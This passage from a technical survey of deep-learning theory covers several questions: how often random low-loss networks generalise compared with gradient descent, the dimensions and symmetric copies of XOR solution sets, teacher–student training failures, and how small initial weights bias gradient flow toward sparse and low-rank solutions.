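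Guessing is practical only for tiny training sets. Coin-toss labels match all 16 labels in a set of binary examples about once in 65,000 attempts, and all 32 in a larger set about once in 4 billion. Pakman and colleagues reached 600 examples with the Wang–Landau method, a random walk that estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk flips a few of the network's +1 and −1 weights at a time and favours combinations with lower estimates. Each visit raises the estimate for that combination, which makes the walk more likely to move to others, until it visits all combinations about equally often. The longest runs took 645 hours.

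Random networks with no training errors were heavily concentrated around one test accuracy. The table compares this accuracy with that of full-batch gradient descent for the smallest of their three models:

| Data set | Training images | Random networks | Gradient descent | Random error ÷ gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
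| MNIST digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

How much the advantage of gradient training shrinks with more data depends on the measure. On the clothing images, it shrinks whether one compares accuracies or errors. On the digits, the accuracy gap shrinks from about 30 to 13.5 percentage points, but the error ratio in the last column grows, as it does in all three models between 30 and 600 images. Some of the narrowing in accuracy may therefore only reflect both methods approaching 100 per cent.

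They see their result as linking Peleg and Hein's work on small training sets to that of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets and estimated volumes with methods from molecular dynamics. In many of Yang and colleagues' models, networks in most of the low-loss volume generalised about as well as those trained with carefully tuned SGD, or better. In one example, the advantage over SGD disappeared when the network was wide enough.

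### Recent theory on random solutions

Recent theorems suggest that architecture matters too. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues study matrix factorisation, where a product of matrices has to fit the data. They prove that solutions found by guessing generalise worse as the matrices become wider, in a setting where gradient descent does better. They also prove that guessing improves with depth. Experiments on classifiers gave different results. Peleg and Hein found that greater width barely affected guessing and greater depth hurt it. In Pakman and colleagues' networks, width helped and depth had mixed effects.

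Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give conditions under which random solutions generalise in ReLU networks with continuous weights. They draw each solution uniformly from the weights in a bounded box that fit the data to a given precision. The proof compares the volumes of good and bad solutions. Suppose a fraction v of the box computes the target accurately on every input and therefore fits any training set. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction t of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is below e^(−tn). On average, bad solutions therefore fill less than e^(−tn) of the box, so good ones make up most of the solution volume once tn is sufficiently larger than log(1/v).

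To bound v from below, Madhow and Wang assume that a small network of width w and depth d can compute the target, and place it inside the larger one of width W and depth D. The small network's units must nearly ignore the spare units, but the spare units' incoming weights can vary freely. This constrains about wWD weights out of roughly W²D. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, it constrains about 100,000 out of 10 million. The error bound is proportional to wdWD/n, apart from logarithmic factors, so here it is uninformative unless n, the number of examples, is well over 100,000. The bound also gets worse as W grows, so it does not conflict with the result for wide matrix factorisations. It applies to uniformly drawn solutions, not to the ones gradient descent reaches.

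### What test accuracy leaves open

Equal test accuracy doesn't imply equal basin shares. Suppose two solution sets both have a test accuracy of 90 per cent. If random sampling reached the first set 99 times out of 100 and training reached the second 99 times out of 100, the two methods would have the same average accuracy even though they almost always reached different sets.

A difference in accuracy is just as ambiguous. In the two-weight network, gradient flow and random sampling of low-loss weights both reach each branch half the time, but gradient flow ends on the central arc of the positive branch more often. If the solutions on that arc generalised better, training would have higher accuracy than sampling, even though each branch's share of the low-loss volume exactly matches how often training reaches it. In a wide network whose solutions form a single connected set, any difference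 between training and sampling would have to come from how often they reach different parts of that set.

The smaller volumes of poisoned networks are consistent with ordinary training preferring large volumes, but these networks were trained on a different loss, so the comparison does not show how often ordinary training would have reached them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* addresses a related puzzle, which is why training on a small part of a large data set never finds the solution found with the full set, even though that solution also fits the small part. According to the volume hypothesis, this is because other solutions fill more space in the small data set's loss landscape. Peleg and Hein had noticed the same failure in their narrowest network, where training on 400 images found weights that generalised well, but SGD did not find such weights with only a few images.

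None of these comparisons measured the dimension of the solution sets or identified which starting weights led to each. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the total probability of the starting weights around a given initialisation that lead to the same final behaviour. They propose using the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the starting weights, but leave the experiment to future work.

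## Which solutions small networks find

Exclusive or (XOR) takes two binary inputs and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. There are only four possible input pairs, but no straight line separates the pairs that return 1 from those that return 0, so a network needs hidden units to fit them. Researchers can train a small network on XOR hundreds of times and see which solutions it reaches.

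### Two experiments on four data points

*Broad Basins and Data Compression*, which came out of a 2022 sprint, reports an experiment that trained networks of several widths on XOR, with 150 runs per setting from Gaussian starting weights. The number of Hessian eigenvalues close to zero at the end of each run served as a measure of the solution set's dimension. Contrary to expectation, the counts formed a fairly symmetric distribution that peaked a little below the highest dimension that still allows a fit, and fewer runs reached that maximum as the networks grew wider.

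One network in the post had two inputs, two hidden units and one output, for a total of nine weights including biases. Four data points limit the rank of its Jacobian to four, so at a perfect fit under squared error, at least five of the nine Hessian eigenvalues are zero. With h hidden units, the network has N = 4h + 1 weights and at least 4h − 3 flat directions. This minimum rises with width regardless of training, so the useful measure of a solution is how many flat directions it has beyond the minimum.

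Hebbar had reported similar results a few months earlier. In networks with about 20 weights and 4 data points, neither dimension nor the complexity of the learned circuit predicted well which solution training would find. In an update, he reported that the more extra weights a network had, the less often training found a solution whose rank was below the number of data points. He guessed that wider networks have more of the less flat solutions. Behaviour on new inputs also became more consistent between runs as the number of extra weights grew, which he found confusing.

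Both sources are forum posts about quick work on tiny tasks, and neither reports measuring a basin. From the sprint's 150 runs, one can estimate how often training ends at each eigenvalue count, with some sampling error. One cannot estimate how often it ends in any one solution set, because runs with equal counts can end in different sets. The participants wrote a program that moves from one solution to another along directions of zero curvature, and it found such paths in the XOR network, but the post does not use it to sort the 150 end points by solution set.

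The eigenvalue count is also only a proxy for dimension, and the post does not say which activation function or loss the networks used. If the loss was cross-entropy, there may have been no exact solution to converge to. The count depends on the threshold for "near zero" too. In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) mapped the minima of XOR networks with hyperbolic-tangent (tanh) units. They treated eigenvalues below 10⁻⁹ as zero, because the smallest truly nonzero eigenvalues were only about ten times larger. Their minima cannot be used to test the claim about dimension, because they penalized all the weights, which turns continuous solution sets into isolated points.

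### Which dimensions an XOR network can have

For XOR, we can calculate the highest dimension that still allows a fit, assuming one hidden layer, biases on every unit, a linear output and squared error.

With tanh units, every set of exact solutions has the same dimension. For any hidden unit with a nonzero output weight, small changes to its incoming weights and bias change the four outputs by s(x)g(x), up to a constant factor, where s(x) is the unit's slope at input x and g is a linear function plus a constant. The slope is always positive, so these changes span three dimensions. Scaling up the output weights and output bias gives a further change proportional to XOR itself, which is zero at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and positive at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first three changes cannot reproduce it, because any such g satisfies g(0, 0) + g(1, 1) = g(0, 1) + g(1, 0), and the left side would have to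 be zero while the right side was positive. The Jacobian therefore has rank four at every exact solution, and by the submersion theorem every solution set has dimension N − 4. The argument works for any smooth activation whose slope is always positive, including the logistic sigmoid used in a related experiment, *Investigating basin volume with XOR networks*. If the sprint used such units, the variation in its counts came from the measurement and not from the solution sets.

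With ReLU units, the nine-weight network's set of solutions can have dimension five or six, depending on which inputs activate each hidden unit. If one hidden unit is active only on (0, 1) and the other only on (1, 0), the outputs on (0, 0) and (1, 1) both equal the output bias. Two of the four constraints are then the same, so the dimension is six. If one unit is active on every input except (0, 0) and the other only on (1, 1), all four constraints are independent and the dimension is five.

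Suppose a wider network has no output weight of exactly zero and no hidden unit exactly at its kink. The extra dimension then appears only if every hidden unit is active on at most one of the four inputs and the inputs that activate any unit all have the same label. A unit active on two or more inputs always brings the rank up to four. The highest possible dimension is therefore N − 3 at any width, and all other exact solutions have dimension N − 4.

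Most of the sprint's findings would follow if its networks were of this kind. In such networks the usual dimension is one below the maximum, and the maximum becomes rarer with width because every unit has to meet the condition. If a unit's incoming weights and bias are independent standard Gaussians, the unit is inactive on all four inputs with probability 0.277. It is active on only one input with probability 0.071 for an input with label 1 and 0.056 for an input with label 0. The probability that all the units meet the condition at the start of training is about 16 per cent in a network of two units and about 1 in 25,000 in a network of ten. Training can change which inputs activate a unit, so these figures only indicate how quickly the chance falls with width.

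This supports one of the post's suggestions, that randomness in the free weights tends to produce Hessians of high rank. It does not explain a symmetric distribution, because exact solutions would give only two values. Counts below N − 4 would have to come from the loss, the threshold, or runs that stopped before converging, when the remaining error can make flat directions look curved.

The post also suggests that training may often end in a lower-dimensional set of solutions. This is possible because even an isolated minimum has a full-dimensional basin, but it does not explain why training would reach the lower-dimensional solutions more often than the others.

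### More copies of the lower-dimensional solutions

The post also suggests that solutions of slightly lower dimension have more symmetric copies. Reordering h hidden units gives up to h! copies, and sign flips multiply this by 2ʰ for tanh units. The total is up to 8 copies with two units and 384 with four.

These factors apply to solutions of any dimension, so they favour lower-dimensional solutions only if the higher-dimensional ones contain interchangeable units. For example, a network might have ten ReLU units, with one active only on (0, 1), one only on (1, 0) and eight on no input. Swapping two inactive units leaves this description unchanged, so there are only 10 × 9 = 90 arrangements. If each of the ten units is active on a different group of inputs, there are 10! arrangements, or about 3.6 million.

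The full count for ten units is even more lopsided. A straight line can divide the four inputs into active and inactive ones in 14 ways, so there are 14¹⁰ ways to assign activity patterns to the units. Solutions with the extra dimension exist for 114,004 of these assignments. Solutions without it exist for at least 15.6 billion, which is the number of assignments in which each of the four inputs has at least one unit to itself. (Those units can correct the output on each input separately, whatever the others do.)

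The suggestion about copies has a sound basis in ReLU networks, although it largely restates the effect of randomness, which is that most ways of setting the units don't meet the strict condition. Counting these settings can also overstate the number of separate solution sets, because each setting marks a region of weight space, and solutions in neighbouring regions can belong to one connected set.

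*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* works out how the separate pieces of the solution set multiply and join in two-layer networks without biases. The paper assumes a smooth activation function and a task that needs at least r hidden units and has only one solution at that width, apart from reordering the units. A network with exactly r hidden units then has r! isolated solutions, and adding one unit connects them all.

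The connection uses the extra unit as a spare. A unit with an output weight of zero is idle, so its incoming weights can take any value. One can set them equal to those of a working unit, then gradually shift the output weight from the working unit to the idle one, which exchanges their roles. The loss stays at zero throughout. Repeating these steps produces any reordering of the units. With tanh units, giving the idle unit the opposite incoming weights and reversing the sign of the output weight as it moves also connects the sign-flipped copies.

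With two necessary units and one spare, the connected set has 12 flat pieces. In six of them, the spare unit is idle. In the other six, it duplicates a necessary unit and the two split that unit's output weight. With three necessary units and one spare, the set has 60 pieces, 24 with an idle unit and 36 with a duplicate.

The pieces can differ in dimension. An idle unit adds one free direction for each network input, because its incoming weights can take any value. A duplicate adds one for each network output, because only the split of the output weights between the copies can vary. If the network has two inputs and one output, the 24 pieces with an idle unit are two-dimensional and the 36 with a duplicate are one-dimensional. A group of units can also cancel out if their incoming weights are equal and their output weights add up to zero. In this network, a canceling group of two adds three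 free directions, one fewer than two idle units.

The difference in numbers becomes much larger with more spare units. The paper's formulas give 20,479,560 pieces for a network of ten units on a task that needs four. If the network has more inputs than outputs, only 5,040 of these pieces have the highest dimension, and in those all six spare units are idle.

The same paper reports training 50 networks of ten units on data generated by a network of four. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Of their 300 spare units, only 34 were idle on their own, and another 54 cancelled in pairs. If the networks had more inputs than outputs, any that ended on a piece with the most dimensions would have six idle units, so at most 5 of the 50 can have done so. This is unusually direct evidence against the idea that training mostly reaches the pieces with the most dimensions, but it concerns places within one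 connected set, not a choice between separate sets.

### Steepness and equipartition

Lucius Bushnaq commented on the sprint post that the number of near-zero eigenvalues might be the wrong thing to measure, because the width and steepness of a basin's walls also matter. He suggested comparing the full eigenvalue spectra of the common and higher-dimensional solutions to see whether the higher-dimensional ones had much larger eigenvalues in their curved directions.

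Having three curved directions instead of four increases the low-loss volume by a factor of about one over the square root of the loss threshold, which is 100 at a threshold of 10⁻⁴. Greater steepness would cancel this if the three remaining Hessian eigenvalues were each about 22 times larger. Such a large difference is not implausible, since Hessian eigenvalues often span several orders of magnitude. The post does not report how the eigenvalues compare. That comparison would also answer only part of his question, because eigenvalues at a minimum describe the centre of a basin and not the position of its outer walls.

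Several commenters saw a link to asymptotic equipartition, a result from information theory. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts. Sequences with about 90 heads are individually less likely, but there are so many of them that nearly every attempt produces one. In the same way, a solution of the highest dimension might be more likely than any other single solution and still be reached from few starting points.

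The equipartition analogy correctly predicts that solutions of the highest dimension become rarer with width. But if each hidden unit independently determined whether it added a flat direction, the most common dimension would fall further below the maximum as the number of units grew, and in the sprint it stayed only a little below. For ReLU networks on XOR, the gap cannot keep growing, because four data points never impose more than four constraints. Whether one extra dimension appears depends on the units jointly. Equipartition might better describe larger data sets, where many constraints could each become redundant independently, but the sprint's participants ran out of time to try more complicated data.

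### Two students with one teacher

In a teacher–student experiment, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. If the student has at least as many units as the teacher, a perfect fit exists, and researchers can record how often training finds it. Most of these experiments compare global minima with higher-loss local minima. They measure the share of starting weights that leads to each kind of minimum more directly than the XOR experiments do, but they test the role of dimension only indirectly.

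Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, solve a case with no bad local minima. The teacher and student networks each add the outputs of two ReLU units without biases. The loss is averaged over Gaussian inputs, and the angle between the teacher's two weight vectors is at most 90 degrees. They prove that every critical point where both student weight vectors are nonzero is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. From almost every start, gradient flow reaches one of the two points where the student's units match the teacher's, in either order.

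If the student's units start from independent draws of the same distribution, the flow reaches each of these two points from half the starts, because swapping the two units' starting weights swaps their destinations. The result also determines the destination when the student's units start on opposite sides of the boundary halfway between the teacher's two weight vectors. The units stay on those sides, so each one ends at the teacher unit on its own side. With Gaussian starting weights, this covers half of all starts.

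Both minima are isolated points, so they have the same dimension, and the theorem does not show whether a set of higher dimension would attract more starting weights. It does describe exactly how starting weights divide among the solutions of a nonlinear network, which is rare. The division depends on where the starting weights lie relative to the teacher's.

### When students fail

When networks have biases and the data set is finite, many more starts fail to reach a global minimum. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) followed gradient flow numerically on 10,000 Gaussian inputs, then refined the end points with a second-order method. They counted a run as reaching a global minimum if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸, a threshold in the wide gap between the losses of successful and failed runs.

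They compared three kinds of teacher. In a maximally dissimilar teacher, the units' weight vectors point in directions as different as possible, and half the output weights are positive. In a minimally dissimilar one, all the vectors lie in a narrow cone and all the output weights are positive. A standard teacher has random directions and signs. The table gives the share of runs that reached a global minimum, for ReLU networks with two inputs and a student of the same width as the teacher. Each entry rests on 1,500 runs:

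| Hidden units | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 50% | 27% | 8% |

Each row uses the same architecture and initialisation distribution, so the differences within a row come from the function the student has to learn. Success was even rarer with 16 units, but those percentages are unreliable because most of the runs did not finish within the time limit.

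The failed runs ended at two kinds of local minimum, which the paper calls out-of-bounds and interior. At an out-of-bounds minimum, a ReLU unit's kink has moved beyond the data, so the unit is either inactive on every input or active on all of them. At an interior minimum, every unit's kink lies within the data, but the units together compute the wrong function. Out-of-bounds minima were more common when the teacher's output weights all had the same sign, and interior minima were more common when the signs were mixed.

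To find out why, Sandbrink and colleagues studied teachers with two units. They first simplified the problem by using infinitely many inputs, fixing the biases at zero and keeping the student's output weights at their best values throughout. When the teacher's output weights had the same sign, none of the 100 starts failed at any of the 16 angles tested between the teacher's weight vectors. When the signs were opposite, some starts failed at each angle, and the share that failed varied with the angle. These starts failed because both student units had aligned with the same teacher unit.

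With finite data and ordinary gradient flow, same-sign teachers also had many failures, and their overall success rate was slightly below that of opposite-sign teachers. The results probably changed because units can leave a bounded data set and never return, whereas infinite Gaussian data has no edge. The effect of the angle in this setting is uncertain, because the main text reports more failures as the angle grows and an appendix reports more successes.

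Within each kind of teacher, students whose units resembled the teacher's at the start reached a global minimum more often and ended out of bounds less often. Initial resemblance did not predict which runs would end at interior minima. In tests with a single unit, no student whose output weight started with the wrong sign matched the teacher, regardless of the direction of its incoming weights.

These experiments contain an indirect test of dimension. If a student has as many ReLU units as its teacher, each working unit usually has one flat direction, from scaling its incoming weights up and its output weight down. If a unit is inactive on every input, all its weights can change freely, which gives D + 2 flat directions for D inputs. A local minimum with one inactive unit and no other redundancy therefore has D + 1 more dimensions than a global minimum. The difference is three dimensions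 with two inputs and nine with eight inputs.

For teachers with four units, the share of runs that failed in any way fell from 35 to 18 per cent between two and eight inputs when the teacher was maximally dissimilar, and from 69 to 37 per cent when it was minimally dissimilar. If dimension dominated, the share of starts that reach minima with inactive units should have risen, because the advantage of those minima in dimension grows rapidly with D. Adding inputs also changes the task, and the two kinds of minimum differ in loss as well as dimension, so the comparison is imperfect.

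Wider students succeed more often. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* reports that students with 5 units learned from a 4-unit teacher in only a fraction of 50 random starts, while students with 45 units succeeded consistently. Width helps more with some teachers than with others. Sandbrink and colleagues cite earlier work by Martinelli, Şimşek, Gerstner and Brea, who found that students of equal width could learn some teachers, while even students twice as wide rarely matched others.

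The geometry paper relates the effect of width to the number of flat pieces. If a narrower network has a critical point that is not a solution, duplicating its units produces families of critical points in a wider network. For tasks that need many units, these families greatly outnumber the pieces of the solution set when the network has only a few spare units, and the reverse holds when it has very many. But counting alone does not explain the failures at width 5. With four necessary units and one spare, the solution set has 360 pieces. If each narrower network had only one critical point, not counting reorderings of its units, duplication would produce just 181 families. Pieces of the solution set would then outnumber families about two to one, even though many starts fail.

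The share of starting weights that reach a given minimum depends on how training changes the weights, not only on the solutions themselves. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Sandbrink and colleagues sped up changes to the output weights and slowed down changes to the hidden units' biases. More students reached a global minimum, mainly because fewer units left the data. Speeding up the biases instead had the opposite effect. The loss function and the dimensions of the solution sets were the same in every case, but different shares of the starting weights led to each set.

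## How small starting weights lead to sparse and low-rank solutions

Within one connected solution set, gradient flow from very small starting weights often ends near a sparse solution, which has few nonzero coefficients, or near a low-rank matrix. Such solutions usually make up a lower-dimensional part of the solution set. This tendency comes from how products of weights grow, and it does not occur in plain linear regression.

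### Linear regression ends at the nearest solution

In linear regression, gradient flow ends at the solution closest to the starting weights, as in the earlier three-weight example. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the same holds for finite step sizes, random batches and any loss with a single minimum at the desired output, as long as training converges to a solution.

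Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, write the end point of gradient descent as A⁺y + (I − A⁺A)θ₀, where the rows of A are the training inputs, y lists the desired outputs and θ₀ is the vector of starting weights. The first term is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. The second is the part of θ₀ that doesn't affect the model's outputs on the training inputs, so training doesn't change it. As the starting weights approach zero, the end point approaches the first term.

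Small starting weights alone do not produce sparse solutions. If the only training example has input x = (1, 2) and desired output 2, linear regression fits it whenever the coefficients satisfy β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. Gradient descent starting from zero ends at (0.4, 0.8), where neither coefficient is zero.

### A model that ends near a sparse solution

Each coefficient can instead be written as a difference of two squares, β_i = u_i² − v_i², with every u_i and v_i starting at the same value α. The model can still represent every linear function, and its coefficients start at zero for any α. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Golan and colleagues (2019) use this model to work out exactly how the initialisation scale affects the solution.

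With one training example and loss ½(β·x − y)², gradient flow gives

du_i/dt = 2x_i(y − β·x)u_i, dv_i/dt = −2x_i(y − β·x)v_i.

Each weight grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size. Let c be four times the error y − β·x, added up over the whole of training. Then u_i ends at α e^(cx_i/2) and v_i at α e^(−cx_i/2), so

β_i = α²(e^(cx_i) − e^(−cx_i)) = 2α² sinh(cx_i).

The only unknown is c, and the requirement that the coefficients fit the example fixes it. For x = (1, 2) and y = 2, the end points are:

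| α | β₁ | β₂ | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 1.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1.0005 |

Large starting weights give almost the same solution as linear regression. Small ones give almost (0, 1), which is sparse.

The solutions form a line in the space of coefficients, and (0, 1) is one point on it. In the space of the four weights, they form a connected three-dimensional set. The solutions that compute (0, 1) also satisfy u₁² = v₁², so they form a two-dimensional part of that set. The flow ends near this part but never on it, because 2α² sinh(c) is positive for every positive α. If the starting weights were random, the probability of ending exactly on it would still be zero, because its basin has only three of the four dimensions.

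This shows that the flow can favour a lower-dimensional part of a solution set. It does not contradict the claim that higher-dimensional solution sets have larger basins, because there is only one solution set here.

### Kernel and rich regimes

Woodworth and colleagues extend the calculation to any number of training examples. Among all solutions, gradient flow ends at the one with the smallest value of

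Q(β) = Σᵢ q(β_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

The one-example formula, β_i = 2α² sinh(cx_i), shows where this comes from. It rearranges to arcsinh(β_i/(2α²)) = cx_i, and the derivative of q(z) is arcsinh(z/2), so the gradient of Q is proportional to x. This is the condition for minimising Q among coefficients that fit the example.

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so when α is large, the flow minimises the sum of squares. For large z, q(z) grows like z log z, only slightly faster than z, so when α is small, the flow nearly minimises the sum of absolute values. On the line β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, the sum of squares is smallest at (0.4, 0.8), and the sum of absolute values is smallest at (0, 1). Moving from the first point to the second raises the sum of squares from 0.8 to 1 but lowers the sum of absolute values from 1.2 to 1.

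With α = 10, training only has to raise u₂ from 10 to about 10.02. The derivative of the output with respect to u₂, 2u₂x₂, hardly changes, so the model behaves as if it were linear in its weights, and the rule for linear regression applies. This is the kernel regime, named after the tangent kernel (the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs), which stays nearly constant during training. With α = 0.01, u₂ and this derivative both grow about a hundredfold. Woodworth and colleagues call the limit of small starting weights, where the gradients change substantially, the "rich regime".

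Woodworth and colleagues show that the flow does not end at the nearest solution in weight space, except in the limits of very large and very small α. In the example with α = 0.01, the nearest solution has β₁ of about 0.00035, but the flow ends at 0.010.

Chou and colleagues predict the end point with a different measure of distance, a Bregman divergence, for models whose coefficients are products of positive factors that all start equal. This divergence falls at the same rate for every solution during training, so the flow reaches the solution that was closest by this measure at the start. The right measure is hard to find, and they warn that one may not exist for other networks and losses.

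The regime matters most when the function to be learned is sparse. Woodworth and colleagues note that when only r of d coefficients are nonzero, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values generalises well once the number of examples is proportional to r log d. In the kernel regime, the number of examples has to be proportional to d.

### How small the starting weights must be

In the two-coefficient example, the error is 2 at the start, so u₂ grows at rate 8 and u₁ at rate 4. While u₂ grows a hundredfold, from 0.01 to about 1, u₁ grows only tenfold, to about 0.1. The model then fits the example, so growth stops with the weaker coefficient at about 0.1² = 0.01.

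The gap is much smaller when the two inputs have similar strengths. With x = (1, 1.1) and y = 1.1, the point (0, 1) still has the smallest sum of absolute values, but gradient descent started at α = 0.01 ends at about (0.317, 0.711). Reducing the first coefficient to 0.01 requires an α of about 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues prove that an exponentially small α is always enough to come close to the smallest sum, and that some problems need α to be about that small.

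Greater depth strengthens the preference for sparse solutions. If the coefficients are differences of cubes, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its square, so once a weight is ahead, its lead grows faster and faster. With cubes in the example where x = (1, 2) and α = 0.01, u₁ only doubles by the time u₂ reaches 1, and β₁ ends below 0.00001.

Chou and colleagues give a guarantee for products of L positive factors that allows much larger starting weights with three factors than with two. If there are 1,000 coefficients and the smallest possible sum is 1, guaranteeing a sum within 10 per cent of the minimum requires an α of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ with two factors and about 0.007 with three.

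Small starting weights also keep gradient descent near the saddle at the origin for longer. To avoid this, Chou and colleagues write the weights as a length times a direction and train the length more slowly, though they caution that slowing it too much makes the calculation numerically unstable. With two factors, a starting length of 0.1, a shortest solution of length 1 and a length trained 100 times more slowly, their theorem gives a guarantee that would otherwise need an α about 3 × 10²⁰ times smaller. The size of the starting weights is therefore a reliable guide to how strongly training favours sparse solutions only if the update rule is also known.

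Woodworth and colleagues looked for the same two regimes in nonlinear networks. They trained ReLU networks with 30 units per layer to match the outputs of a smaller teacher network on 10 points from a circle, and multiplied a standard set of starting weights by different factors. Large factors kept the gradients nearly unchanged and led to high test error. The standard weights lay close to the boundary between the regimes. On handwritten digits, a network with 5,000 hidden units and large starting weights had a test error of 2.4 per cent, no better than a linear model on random features. These experiments support the idea that the initialisation scale affects which solution training finds, but Woodworth and colleagues measured test error and changes in the gradients, not whether the solutions were sparse or low-dimensional.

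### Rank grows one step at a time

The components of a matrix grow at unequal rates in the same way. Suppose a network has to reproduce a symmetric matrix Y with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1 by a product UUᵀ, and the loss is a quarter of the squared difference. If the starting product is small and has the same eigenvectors as Y, each of its eigenvalues w follows

dw/dt = 2w(σ − w),

where σ is the matching eigenvalue of Y. While w is small it grows exponentially at rate 2σ, and it levels off as it approaches σ.

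If all three eigenvalues start at 10⁻⁶, they reach half their final size at times 2.5, 3.6 and 6.9. At time 5, they are about 3, 1.99 and 0.02, so the product is close to the best rank-two approximation to Y. That approximation is a saddle of the loss, where the third eigenvalue would stay at zero if it were exactly zero but grows from any small positive value. Training thus passes near saddles of rank zero, one and two before it reaches Y, and the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus.

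Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus in training but not the steps between them. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that gradient flow in these networks stays near each saddle for a time of order log(1/ρ), where ρ is the initialisation scale, then moves to the next in a time that does not depend on ρ. The paper credits this mechanism, known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics, to Jacot and colleagues.

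The starting matrix need not line up with the target. For a general small start, *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that the product still comes close to the best approximation of each rank in turn. One condition is that

(log(1/α) + log c)/(log(1/α) + log C)

exceeds the ratio of each singular value to the one before it, where α is the scale of the starting product and c and C are constants. If c were 0.1 and C were 10, a ratio of 0.5 would require α below 10⁻³, and a ratio of 0.9 would require α below 10⁻¹⁹. Two equal singular values can never meet the condition, so they need not appear one at a time.

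In this example the flow ends at Y itself, whatever its rank, because the data determine every entry. Stepwise growth affects the final rank only if the data leave some of the matrix undetermined. The flow can then stop at the first rank that fits, before the remaining components have grown. For this case, Li, Luo and Lyu found that gradient flow in the limit of infinitesimal starting weights is equivalent to a procedure called Greedy Low-Rank Learning (summarised in Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). The procedure starts at the zero matrix, raises the rank by one in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, reduces the loss as far as that rank allows, and repeats until the matrix fits the data. Each step is only locally the best, so the final rank need not be the lowest possible.

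For a product UUᵀ, gradient flow multiplies the starting U by an invertible matrix, so the rank cannot fall in finite time. The components that don't grow remain small but nonzero, and the end point is usually a full-rank matrix close to a low-rank one.

Coefficients do not always grow in order from strongest to weakest. In the model with squared weights, log u_i equals log α plus twice the accumulated downward slope of the loss in the direction of β_i, so a coefficient becomes large once that accumulated slope reaches about ½ log(1/α). With several training examples, fitting one part of the data changes the slopes for all the other coefficients, and so changes which of them reaches the threshold next. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) describes such a threshold rule and contrasts it with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for flat minima. That method also amplifies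 features one after another, but for a reason that does not depend on small starting weights, so stepwise learning alone does not show that training is moving between saddles.

### When the preference fails

Small starting weights do not produce a sparse solution if the inputs are equally strong. With x = (1, 1) and y = 1, the formula gives β₁ = β₂ = ½ for every α. All the solutions between (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum of absolute values, so minimising that sum does not favour any one of them.

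The sparse solution can also be the wrong one. In the original example, the data could have come from the coefficients (2, 0), which are just as sparse as (0, 1), but the flow would still end near (0, 1). Chou and colleagues state the exact condition under which minimizing the sum of absolute values recovers every vector with at most s nonzero coefficients. For each nonzero change to the coefficients that leaves the training outputs unchanged, any s entries must have a smaller total absolute value than the remaining entries. Here the change (2, −1) leaves the output unchanged, and its first entry has a larger absolute value than its second, so the condition fails even for s = 1.

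Both layers have to start small. Suppose the coefficients are products, β_i = u_iv_i, with every u_i starting at a and every v_i at zero. The network's output is then zero at the start. Solving the flow as before gives

β_i = (a²/2) sinh(cx_i),

with c again fixed by the fit. This is the earlier formula with α = a/2. A start with a = 20 therefore ends near (0.4, 0.8), although one layer and the output both start at exactly zero. Vardi reports that in linear networks more generally the solution depends on the relative sizes of the layers as well as on the overall scale.

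The architecture can remove the preference for sparse solutions. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, prove that the solution reached by a fully connected linear network with one output approaches the one of least Euclidean length as the starting weights shrink to zero. For x = (1, 2), the limit is (0.4, 0.8), which has no zero coefficients, whereas the model with squared weights favors a sparse solution. That model gives each coefficient its own weights, so the coefficients grow separately. In a fully connected network, growth from near zero is fastest along one direction in input space, here the direction of x, and all the coefficients along it grow together. Favoring low rank doesn't narrow the choice of solution either, because a linear map to one output has rank at most one.

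### Low rank in leaky ReLU networks

For some nonlinear classifiers, low rank appears at any initialisation scale. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) studies networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which output z if z is positive and γz otherwise, with γ between 0 and 1. The hidden layer is trained on two classes while the output weights stay fixed. If the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, gradient flow drives the loss towards zero and the weights grow without bound, but the weight matrix converges in direction to a matrix of rank at most two.

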